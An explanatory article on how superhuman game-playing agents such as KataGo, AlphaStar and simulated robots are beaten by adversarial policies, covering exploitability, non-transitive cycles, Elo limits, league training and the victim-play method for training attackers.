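# How trained game-playing agents are beaten by unusual human play and adversarial policies

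## What it means to beat a trained agent

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game. Its policy gives each available move a probability in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by playing, making moves that led to wins more likely and moves that led to losses less likely. Agents trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go, chess and several video games, but some of them lose repeatedly to opponents who are not good at the game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs that lost to human amateurs but won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

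Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Black and White take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones, removing it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it. At the end, each player scores the points they occupy or surround. White, who moves second, typically receives 7.5 extra points, and the half point rules out draws.

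### How a Go program chooses a move

KataGo is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a board position and produces two outputs that matter for play. The policy head gives each legal move a probability of being a good one, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from that position. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how a tree search combines these outputs.

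The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It starts from the current position and walks down the tree, and at each branching point it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions examined after $c$, $P(c)$ is the policy head's probability for $c$, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has gone through $c$. The $V(c)$ term draws the search towards moves that have looked good so far. The rest of the formula draws it towards moves that the policy head rates highly but the search has hardly tried. When a walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, the program adds it, and a new walk begins from the top of the tree. After the last walk, KataGo usually plays the move that the most walks went through.

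Researchers measure search in visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move. At one visit there is no search, and KataGo follows its policy head. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional at one visit and better than any human above 128 visits. More visits make the program stronger, but the search doesn't spread them evenly over the board. While developing KataGo, Wu noticed that the search could miss a good move because it gave the move a low evaluation at first and never returned to it, so he made the program spend extra visits on such moves during training.

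The weights come from self-play, in which the agent learns from games against copies of itself. KataGo starts with random moves. Training then adjusts the value head to predict the results of the games and the policy head to predict the moves that the tree search favoured. Since the network with search generally plays better than the network alone, the policy head has a somewhat stronger player to imitate, and each improvement in the network improves the next round of searches. Wu's main run produced 4.2 million games in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games, all played by KataGo against itself.

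### Best response and exploitability

A record of wins shows how an agent does on average against the opponents it has faced. Game theorists usually ask how it would do against the opponent most able to beat it. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, illustrates the difference with two chess moves, one that wins a pawn whatever the reply and another that wins a rook against nearly every reply but loses a queen to one, and a player who prepares for the worst case takes the pawn.

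The best response to a policy is the opposing policy that scores highest against it. In the notation of Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, $v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is player 1's average score when player 1 follows policy $\pi_1$ and player 2 follows $\pi_2$. In a zero-sum game the opponent does best by making that score as low as possible, so the best response is

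$$b(\pi_1)=\arg\min_{\pi_2} v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

If both sides play perfectly, player 1 averages a fixed score $v_1^*$, the value of the game. The exploitability of $\pi_1$ is the distance by which it falls short of that value against its best response:

$$\delta_1(\pi_1)=v_1^*-v_1\big(\pi_1,b(\pi_1)\big)$$

Timbers and colleagues average the shortfalls on the two sides for an agent that plays both. An agent with zero exploitability plays optimally, and Schmid notes that it cannot lose on average to anyone if it alternates sides.

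Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. Let a win count 1 point and a loss −1. The value of the game is 0, because a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even against everyone. Now take a player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who always plays paper, this player loses with rock, ties with paper and wins with scissors:

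$$\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac14(0)+\tfrac14(+1)=-0.25$$

An opponent who always plays rock would only break even, and one who always plays scissors would lose 0.25 points a game. No mix of the three moves can do better than the best of them, so constant paper is the best response and the exploitability is 0.25. Against a uniformly random opponent the same player breaks even, so no number of those games would reveal the fault. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a poker program of that name, gives a more extreme example in which a perfect player only ties with someone who almost always plays rock. It also reports that three programs from recent computer poker competitions were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

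Calculating exploitability exactly requires going through the whole game tree. That is barely feasible for the two-player, fixed-bet version of Texas hold'em, which Timbers and colleagues put at about $10^{14}$ decision points. Go has around $10^{170}$ decision points. Researchers can instead freeze the agent, so that it stops learning and follows the same policy in every game. Its opponent then faces an ordinary one-player problem, and reinforcement learning can search for a good solution. A policy trained this way to beat one particular agent is called an adversarial policy, and the agent is its victim. The adversary's winnings put a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since a true best response would win at least as much.

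Exploitability is a coarse measure for games like chess and Go. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play with an agent that always resigns. Both are as exploitable as possible, but few people would call them equally weak. Timbers and colleagues therefore propose also considering how much training an adversary needs before it starts to win.

### Cycles and ratings

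Constant paper beats the rock-heavy player in the example, but it is a terrible strategy because constant scissors beats it every time. The rock-heavy player, in turn, beats constant scissors. A game is non-transitive when it allows such cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Go has cycles too, and Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that one is at least $2^{1000}$ strategies long. Two players can send each other 1,000 bits through their choice of moves on half the board while either can still win, so strategies can be designed to use these signals to recognise each other and then win or lose as the cycle requires. Nobody plays like that in practice. Czarnecki and colleagues suspect that cycles matter less as skill rises, so that among very strong players the better one wins.

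The usual way of measuring strength takes this for granted. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a single number. If A's rating is $R_A$ and B's is $R_B$, then A's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A's expected score $E_A$ is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, 0.64 when A leads by 100 points and 0.76 when A leads by 200. If A scores $S_A$ in a game, A's rating changes by $K(S_A-E_A)$, where $K$ is a constant, often 16 or 32. An upset therefore moves the ratings more than an expected result does.

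A single rating per player cannot represent a cycle. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so the formula predicts an even contest between paper and rock. They also examined a cycle among three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo using only its value network, another using only its policy network, and an older program called Zen.

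| Pairing | Measured win rate of the first | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) against AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% |

The ratings get the favourite wrong in two of the three pairings. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that where cycles exist, ratings also depend on who plays whom. Suppose A beats B in three games out of four, B beats C in three out of four, and C beats A in three out of four. If A and C never meet, A's rating settles about 191 points above B's and 382 above C's. The formula then gives A a 90% chance of beating C, although A would win only a quarter of their games. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of Elo* that even without cycles, a player who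 narrowly beats everyone can end up rated below one who narrowly loses to that player and easily beats the rest.

Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating at about 4,500 Elo with 512 visits, when the top human was rated 3,845. That gap would give KataGo an expected score of about 0.98. They reached the estimate through a chain of comparisons between programs, with a few games against professionals at one end, and they acknowledge that it assumes transitivity at high levels of play. The margin is wide enough that KataGo is probably superhuman in normal play, but the estimate doesn't show how it would do against an opponent outside that chain.

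### Three ways to win

An agent can lose a game without having a specific weakness. Its opponent may have played better, by reading further ahead or judging positions more accurately, and should then also beat the other players the agent beats. Anyone with enough computing power could beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer or letting the copy search more deeply. Wang and colleagues would not count that as an attack, and to rule it out they track how much computation their adversaries use in training and during play.

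An opponent may also start with an advantage. In Go, a weaker player can receive handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start of the game. Wang and colleagues think a professional with nine handicap stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time. They are also unimpressed by an experiment in which other researchers made KataGo play badly by adding two moves to the board, because an attacker who can dictate an opponent's moves could simply make it resign.

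An adversary that exploits a specific weakness plays legal moves from an even start and steers the agent into a kind of position that the agent plays badly. Wang and colleagues recognise this by a cycle in which the adversary beats the agent but loses to players whom the agent beats.

Wang and colleagues' strongest adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. By the Elo formula, that win rate would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, which is itself far stronger than any human. Yet one member of the team, a novice at Go, beat the adversary. The team put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. The adversary chose its moves against people as though they were KataGo, which probably hurt its results, but the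 team doubts that a better model of its human opponents would have changed much, because the adversary does poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

The size of the cycle matters. AlphaGo and Zen formed one without anybody looking for a weakness, and a 60% win rate may reflect a clash of styles, or luck if there are few games. Style and luck make much weaker explanations when an opponent wins nearly every game against a superhuman program and then loses to a beginner.

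The test works less well when a strong player exploits the weakness, because such a player beats most other people too. Handicaps can help here. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among Wang's co-authors, learned the ring trick from the adversary's games, gave a top-ranked KataGo bot nine handicap stones and still won, which better play cannot plausibly explain. Another check is to remove the suspected weakness and see whether the wins stop. Wang and colleagues did this with an earlier adversary by adding a rule to KataGo that barred one particular blunder and left its general strength about the same. The adversary had been winning almost every game, but it lost all 1,000 games against the modified program.

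## Why self-play and opponent leagues leave weaknesses

Self-play can remove some weaknesses and leave others, such as KataGo's. If an agent has a fault, the copy it plays against can win more games by exploiting it, and the agent then learns a defence. Wang and colleagues expect this process to fix most faults that are easy to find. Harder ones can survive, partly because an agent can lose an old defence while it learns a new one, and partly because it learns little about positions that neither copy plays into.

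### Going round in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns to beat one that always plays rock will always play paper, its successor will always play scissors, and the next will return to rock. Each policy beats the one before it in every game, so tests against the latest predecessor would show constant progress. Yet every policy in the sequence has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in this game. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article about its program for the video game StarCraft II, attributes such cycles to forgetting, in which an agent keeps improving against its current self but can no longer beat an earlier version.

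Fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, breaks the cycle by keeping old opponents. Each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. The table shows this process starting from a policy that always plays rock. Ties between best responses go to the one that beats the most recent policy.

| Rock, paper and scissors policies so far | Best response to their average | Points it wins per game |
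|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Paper | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 0 | Scissors (tied with paper) | 1/3 |
| 1, 2, 1 | Scissors | 1/4 |
| 1, 2, 2 | Scissors | 1/5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Rock (tied with scissors) | 1/6 |

The last column is the exploitability of the average. It keeps falling in the same way, reaching 0.01 after 100 policies, when the average plays each option about a third of the time. In any two-player zero-sum game, fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. Both policies have zero exploitability.

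This guarantee holds only for the average. Each policy in the table still plays only rock, only paper or only scissors, so it loses every game to an opponent who plays the move that beats it. To play safely, an agent has to pick one of the policies at random before each game, or learn a single policy that behaves like the whole mixture.

The guarantee also assumes that each new policy is a best response, which reinforcement learning may not find. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units even if skilful use of aircraft would win. DeepMind describes a feedback loop in which training concentrates on the strategies that are easiest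 to improve, and the neglected ones look increasingly weak by comparison. If an agent's copies have all stopped using aircraft, it gets no practice against aircraft.

Training an agent to maximize its average result against past opponents can also leave weaknesses in place. If an agent plays 900 past opponents equally often, losing every game to one of them and winning all the others, it still wins 99.9% of its games. Fixing that weakness would barely raise its average, but a person who discovered the one opponent's strategy could use it every time. Vinyals and colleagues make the same point about rare but strong counter-strategies, which an agent can ignore when it plays against a uniform mixture of opponents.

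KataGo's training was even further from idealised self-play, because it did not involve best responses to a growing list of past policies. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo was highly exploitable despite the convergence proofs for the idealised version.

### Positions that neither copy reaches

An agent in self-play learns from the positions that it and its copy reach. If both avoid some type of position, the network receives few corrections there and must rely on what it learned from other positions. If such a position came up in one game in a million, KataGo's 57 million training games would contain it 57 times.

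Using a copy as the opponent makes this worse, because both sides share the same misjudgement. If the network wrongly evaluates a group of stones as safe, the agent that owns the group won't defend it and the copy won't attack it. The games then end without testing the evaluation, so their results contain no evidence of the error.

There is some direct evidence that lack of practice contributed to KataGo's trouble with rings of stones. In December 2022 its developers began starting 0.08% of the self-play games from positions where an attack on a ring was already under way. Wang and colleagues report that their adversary's win rate then dropped steadily, although they later retrained the adversary to win again.

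Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searched more systematically for positions that TiZero, an agent for a football video game, had not been trained on. The search divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position, repeatedly altered the starting situation in each, and kept the situations in which TiZero fell furthest short of a reference policy. It found varied failures, including one involving the offside rule. Some of these may matter little in a real match, because the search could place the ball anywhere, whereas an opponent would have to bring the situation about by playing.

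More varied opponents should help with coverage, but they don't solve the problem alone. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) showed that agents trained together can overfit to each other, so that what they learn doesn't carry over to other partners or opponents. A policy trained only against Nash equilibrium play can also overfit, because it gets no experience of the parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches.

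### Whether cycles fade with skill

Self-play might cycle through strategies early in training and then settle down if such cycles occurred mainly among weak players. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that the games people enjoy tend to work this way. Such games must reward practice, so they have a strong element of skill, but they also offer many styles of play, and at middling levels one style can counter another. Fewer styles remain viable near perfect play, and there is also little variety at the bottom because very few strategies lose to everybody. If strength is drawn as height and the number of strategies that form cycles as width, the game looks like a spinning top.

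Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, a result about the wide middle of the spinning top. The same method shows that even tic-tac-toe has room for any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies. The proof doesn't show that the spinning top narrows, so they used experiments to investigate that.

Researchers created about 1,000 agents for each of several small games, including Go on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards, by varying how far the agents searched and how they chose at random. Some of the agents tried to lose. The researchers measured how every agent did against every other, calculated a Nash equilibrium, and grouped the agents in it into one cluster. They then removed those agents and repeated the calculation on the rest. In a game without cycles, each cluster contains one agent, while in rock-paper-scissors all three options fall in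 the same cluster.

The clusters were largest among agents of medium strength and smaller among the weakest and strongest, though on the 3 by 3 Go board even the strongest agents formed clusters of more than one. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in Xiangqi (Chinese chess), where cycles were most common around the middle ratings.

Czarnecki and colleagues explain how this shape affects training using an idealised game whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles exist only within layers. Suppose a program keeps a population of past policies, and each new policy must beat all of them before it replaces one. New policies may come from the same layer for a while, but if the population is large enough to hold the whole layer, the program eventually runs out of candidates there and the next policy must come from a higher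 layer. If there are no cycles, a population of one is enough, which is ordinary self-play. If the layers get smaller towards the top, a program that starts out strong, thanks to tree search or human examples, needs to keep fewer past policies.

The Go results fit poorly with this account. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and novices beat the adversary. In a strictly layered game, all three would have to share a layer, even though KataGo is far stronger than any human. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games aren't layered this neatly. Their looser version ranks whole clusters and allows individual upsets, so the Go results don't refute it. The results also don't refute the claim that cycles vanish at the very top, where exploitability is zero.

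They do undermine the inference that an agent stronger than any human is close to perfect play. KataGo may be far stronger than the best human players and still be far from perfect, at a level where many cycles are possible. The experiments on small games could easily have missed such cycles, because agents that differ in search depth and random choices are unlikely to include one built to beat a particular opponent.

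The StarCraft evidence is also harder to interpret than the evidence from board games. Czarnecki and colleagues found a spinning top among AlphaStar's training opponents, but warn that it has this shape partly because each opponent had trained to beat earlier ones. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found a strong correlation between strength and the number of cycles in the same data, but not in the board game Hex.

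### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a general method for choosing training opponents. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes it as repeatedly enlarging a restricted game, in which each player chooses from a short list of complete policies. The algorithm of Lanctot and colleagues runs as follows:

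1. Give each player a starting policy, such as one that moves at random.
2. Play the policies against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. From the table, calculate a meta-strategy for each player, which assigns a probability to every policy on that player's list.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against frozen opponents drawn from the other player's meta-strategy.
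5. Add the new policies to the lists, play the missing match-ups, and go back to step 3.

The result depends heavily on the probabilities chosen in step 3. With $K$ policies on the opponent's list, the probabilities $(0,\ldots,0,1)$ make the new policy respond only to the latest opponent, which leads to the endless cycle in rock-paper-scissors. The probabilities $(1/K,\ldots,1/K)$ give fictitious play. A third option is to use a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, as in the older double oracle algorithm.

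Rock-paper-scissors shows how double oracle works. Both players start by always playing rock, and the best response is paper. When only rock and paper are available, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next response is scissors. Once all three are available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can beat that, so the algorithm stops.

Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Policy Space Response Oracles* that, in the worst case, PSRO has to list every option in a game before it reaches an equilibrium, and that in some games the number of rounds grows exponentially. The equilibrium version of PSRO converges in finite games if training always has some chance of finding an improvement where one exists, but for a game the size of Go, that may take far longer than is practical. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019)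 notes that the usual theoretical guarantees don't extend beyond two-player zero-sum games.

When training stops early, the equilibrium holds only among the policies found so far. It can also give most of them a probability of zero, so new policies never practise against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability for every policy. With ten policies and an exploration setting of 0.1, each gets at least 1%. This preserves practice against known opponents, but it can't add a strategy that no training run has found.

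The same limitation affects the test for when to stop. If reinforcement learning fails to find a better response, there may be none, or the search may have been too weak. Bighashdel and colleagues interpret such a result cautiously: "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE [Nash equilibrium]".

### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, each player picks one of three races with different units, then gathers resources and builds an army while seeing only what their own units can see. DeepMind's program AlphaStar first learned to imitate moves from 971,000 recorded human games. Vinyals and colleagues then trained it in a league made up of agents that were still learning and frozen copies of earlier agents.

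The main agents, one for each race, were the ones intended for use. They spent 35% of their training games on self-play and 50% against past players in the league. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old opponents that they could no longer beat, or more self-play if there were none. The league chose past opponents according to how much trouble they caused. If $p_B$ is the agent's chance of beating opponent $B$, the probability of playing $B$ is

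$$\frac{(1-p_B)^k}{\sum_C (1-p_C)^k}$$

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents $C$, and a larger $k$ puts more weight on the hard ones. Take $k=2$ and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. It would play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of games. This rule, called prioritised fictitious self-play, makes it costly to ignore a rare strategy that wins.

The league trained three main exploiters to find weaknesses in the current main agents. An exploiter that hardly ever won could practise against earlier versions of those agents first. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps, the league stored a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to the network trained to imitate humans. The reset encouraged it to find a different weakness.

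Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. They trained against all past players. The league stored a copy of an exploiter when it won more than 70% of its games against every player, or after 2 billion steps, and the exploiter then had a 25% chance of being reset. Main exploiters did not target league exploiters, so a league exploiter could rely on a strategy that was easy to beat. DeepMind compares exploiters to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to win against everyone.

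Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the design in smaller training runs, with one map and one race. Main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The paper's Elo formula uses $e$ instead of the usual 10, so the total gain of 284 points corresponds to an expected score of about 67% rather than 84%. The researchers also compared whole leagues by letting each choose its best mixture of players, which they treat as a measure of exploitability. The three versions scored 6%, 35% and 62% on this measure.

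A separate comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose their opponents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Worst win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
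| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by self-play came within 21 points of the best rating, but on average they lost more than half their games against whichever earlier version was hardest for them. Agents trained by fictitious self-play could still beat their old opponents but learned much more slowly. Combining self-play with games against hard past opponents kept most of the benefits of both methods.

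The full training run lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Counting only wins of at least 70%, Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. This is partly because there were more exploiters than main agents. But even if main agents made up only a quarter of the players, one in 64 groups of three would consist entirely of main agents, so there would be tens of thousands of cycles among them if cycles were spread evenly. Looking only at the main agents would have missed nearly all the cycles and suggested that strong StarCraft play is almost free of them.

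The main agents showed signs of becoming more robust. Main exploiters had less success against them as training went on, and the main agents improved against 17 strategies kept out of their training. But an exploiter can only reveal weaknesses it learns to exploit. In the smaller runs, an agent without any human data reached a rating of just 149, and DeepMind thinks that even a diverse league would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies without prior knowledge. Every exploiter could therefore miss a strategy that human players rarely use and that takes many coordinated steps. AlphaStar's online games against people did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play, as Vinyals and colleagues note.

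### New exploiters in Street Fighter

A more direct test is to freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent against it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) reports such a test, which Ding ran with Wenzhe Li, Seth Karten and Chi Jin in the fighting game Street Fighter II. Both players controlled the character Ryu. The agents saw the game as images and could perform Ryu's special moves with a single action instead of a sequence of buttons.

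All the agents started from a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent. The researchers then continued training in five ways. In independent learning, two agents learned at the same time, each facing the other's current version. Two-timescale learning was the same except that one agent learned much more slowly. The other three methods were fictitious self-play, PSRO and an AlphaStar-style league.

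For each method, the researchers froze the agent with the highest Elo rating and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. They repeated this with three random seeds. The table gives results for agents playing on the left and right sides of the screen. Ding measures exploitability as the exploiter's win rate, so an unexploitable agent would score about 0.5, not 0.

| Training method | Steps, millions (left / right) | Best Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
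|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy only | – | – | 0.99 ± 0.02 / 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 0.96 ± 0.03 / 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| Two-timescale learning | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 0.96 ± 0.02 / 0.90 ± 0.05 |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 1.00 ± 0.00 / 0.95 ± 0.01 |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 0.97 ± 0.02 / 0.88 ± 0.05 |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 0.94 ± 0.05 / 0.94 ± 0.00 |

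The exploiters beat every agent at least 88% of the time. League and PSRO agents were harder to exploit than the starting policy and agents trained with fictitious self-play, but little or no harder than agents trained with independent learning. Averaged over the two sides, exploiters won 94% of games against league agents, 92.5% against PSRO agents and 93.5% against independent learning agents. With three seeds, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

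On the left side, the league agent was rated 600 points above the independent learner, after about 14 times as much training. It had become much better at beating the other agents in the comparison without becoming much harder for a new opponent to beat. Results from the league's own exploiters had already suggested this during training. At one stage, a main exploiter beat all the saved earlier versions of the main agent with high probability, while the current main agent beat nearly every agent in the league. Each repair dealt with the opponents the league had found, but the next exploiter could look for a different weakness.

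These agents were not superhuman, which limits the comparison with KataGo. The game's built-in opponent was rated 1,395 and 1,541 on the two sides, higher than most of the trained agents. So an exploiter could have won partly by being a better fighter, and Ding doesn't report whether the exploiters lost to players the agents beat. Training used one server with eight graphics processors, far less computing power than AlphaStar used, so a larger league might do better.

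The researchers also played against the agents. The agents behaved sensibly in some ways, such as defending when a person attacked, but simple tactics still beat them fairly consistently. One was to stay in a defensive posture and kick low at the right moments. Ding doesn't give the number of players or games, so it is hard to say how reliable the tactic was.

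## How an adversarial policy is trained

The exploiters in the Street Fighter test were trained against frozen agents, which no longer learned. Each frozen agent was therefore a fixed part of the environment, like the rules of the game, and learning to beat it was an ordinary single-player learning problem.

The same is true of the rock-heavy player from the earlier example. If its habits never change, the three moves against it are like three slot machines, and only paper makes a profit on average. A learner only has to try each move often enough to find the profitable one, without reasoning about its opponent.

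Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, describe the general version. Suppose the game is in state $s$, the adversary takes action $a$ and the victim takes action $b$. The rules give a probability $T(s'\mid s,a,b)$ that the game moves to state $s'$. Since the victim always draws $b$ from the same policy $\pi_v$, the adversary faces a one-player game with transition probabilities

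$$T_{\text{adv}}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi_v(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

The adversary tries to maximise its expected total reward, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes earlier rewards count a little more. Even if the adversary knows the rules, it doesn't know the victim's policy, $\pi_v$, so it cannot calculate the best policy and has to learn one by playing.

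Gleave and colleagues assume black-box access, meaning the attacker can play against the victim as often as it likes and observe its actions, but cannot look inside its network. They also assume the victim is frozen, and defend this by pointing out that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop training it so that it doesn't acquire new faults.

### Robots that win by falling over

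Gleave and colleagues tried this on four contests between simulated robots. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids wrestle in a round arena, and the last one standing wins. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each robot senses the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

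The victims came from a public collection by Trapit Bansal and colleagues, who had trained them for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Each victim had trained against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, which is the usual way to keep an agent from forgetting how to play against them.

Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number its victim trained for. It used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method that shifts a policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. The only reward came at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training against one victim took about 8 hours on four processor cores. The researchers trained five adversaries per victim from different random starting points, kept the best one and tested it over 1,000 games.

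In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of its games as the blocker, while a normal opponent won 47%. The adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary that kept goal in Kick and Defend didn't stand up either.

In the sumo game, a wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normal opponents did. Even the best of these results depends partly on a rule change. In the original contest, a wrestler that fell before its opponent touched it got a draw, so some of the adversary's wins might have been draws.

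Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat most victims. Gleave and colleagues tested this with opponents that moved at random or went limp, which were also unfamiliar to the victims. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. They won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, but a goalkeeper can win there just because the kicker misses. The adversaries must therefore have found particular positions that disrupted the victims.

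A further experiment shows how the blocker was winning. Without retraining either side, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by showing it a fixed, typical starting position for the blocker instead of the real one.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it worse at getting past a normal blocker, but the adversary could then almost never beat it. This shows that the adversary had been winning through what the runner sensed. If it had been physically in the way, the blinded runner would have run into it. The result is odd in terms of decision theory, because an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by having more information.

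The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the internal activity of a victim's network in games against a normal opponent, then measured how typical its activity was in other games. Activity was least typical against the adversaries. But it was nearly as unusual against random opponents, which most victims beat easily, so unusual activity can't fully explain the victims' losses to adversaries.

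The adversaries did much worse in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this, because an opponent observes only 15 numbers from an ant's joints, compared with 24 from a humanoid's, which leaves an adversary less to manipulate. The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation, because a four-legged robot is also harder to topple than a two-legged one.

Retraining helped the victim against the adversary it trained against. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10% after the runner trained against it, but the runner could no longer play well against the normal blocker. A second runner, trained against both opponents, resisted the adversary equally well and kept most of its ordinary skill. The normal blocker won 57% of games against it, up from just under half before retraining.

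The researchers then froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They used a different method, lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging because the adversaries could no longer confuse the retrained runners from a distance and had to make contact.

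### Searching with the victim's network

These victims were much worse than people at their tasks, and a slight change in how a two-legged robot moves can make it fall. Wang and colleagues cite both differences to explain why Go is a harder target. A Go program chooses between separate moves, and a strong one checks its choice by searching ahead. An untrained player also almost never beats a strong Go program by luck, so a reward for winning gives it nothing to learn from.

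Wang and colleagues give the attacker somewhat more access than Gleave and colleagues did. Their attacker has grey-box access, which means it can run the victim's network on any position and see the outputs, but cannot read the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access. During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, unlike the attacker in Kujur's *When Actions Disappear* (2026), which deletes some of the victim's legal moves.

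The training method, victim-play, adapts the self-play procedure that produced KataGo. The adversary has a network with the same kinds of outputs as KataGo's and chooses its moves by tree search. It plays complete games against the frozen victim, but its network learns only from positions where the adversary was to move, because learning from the victim's turns would train it to imitate the victim.

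The search also has to change. A tree search must predict how the opponent will reply. In self-play, a program predicts the replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy. In victim-play, the opponent is a different program that plays differently. Wang and colleagues therefore developed Adversarial MCTS, a version of the Monte Carlo tree search that KataGo uses.

On the adversary's own turns, the search follows moves by the same formula as KataGo. The difference is on the other side's turns. With $V$, $P$ and $N$ as in KataGo's formula, and $V$ measured from the searching player's point of view, an ordinary search follows the reply

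$$\arg\min_c\left[V(c)-\alpha\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'}N(c')}}{1+N(c)}\right]$$

where $\alpha$ controls how much the search explores. This gradually concentrates on the replies that are worst for the searching player. Adversarial MCTS instead draws the reply at random from the victim's own policy, $c\sim\pi_v$.

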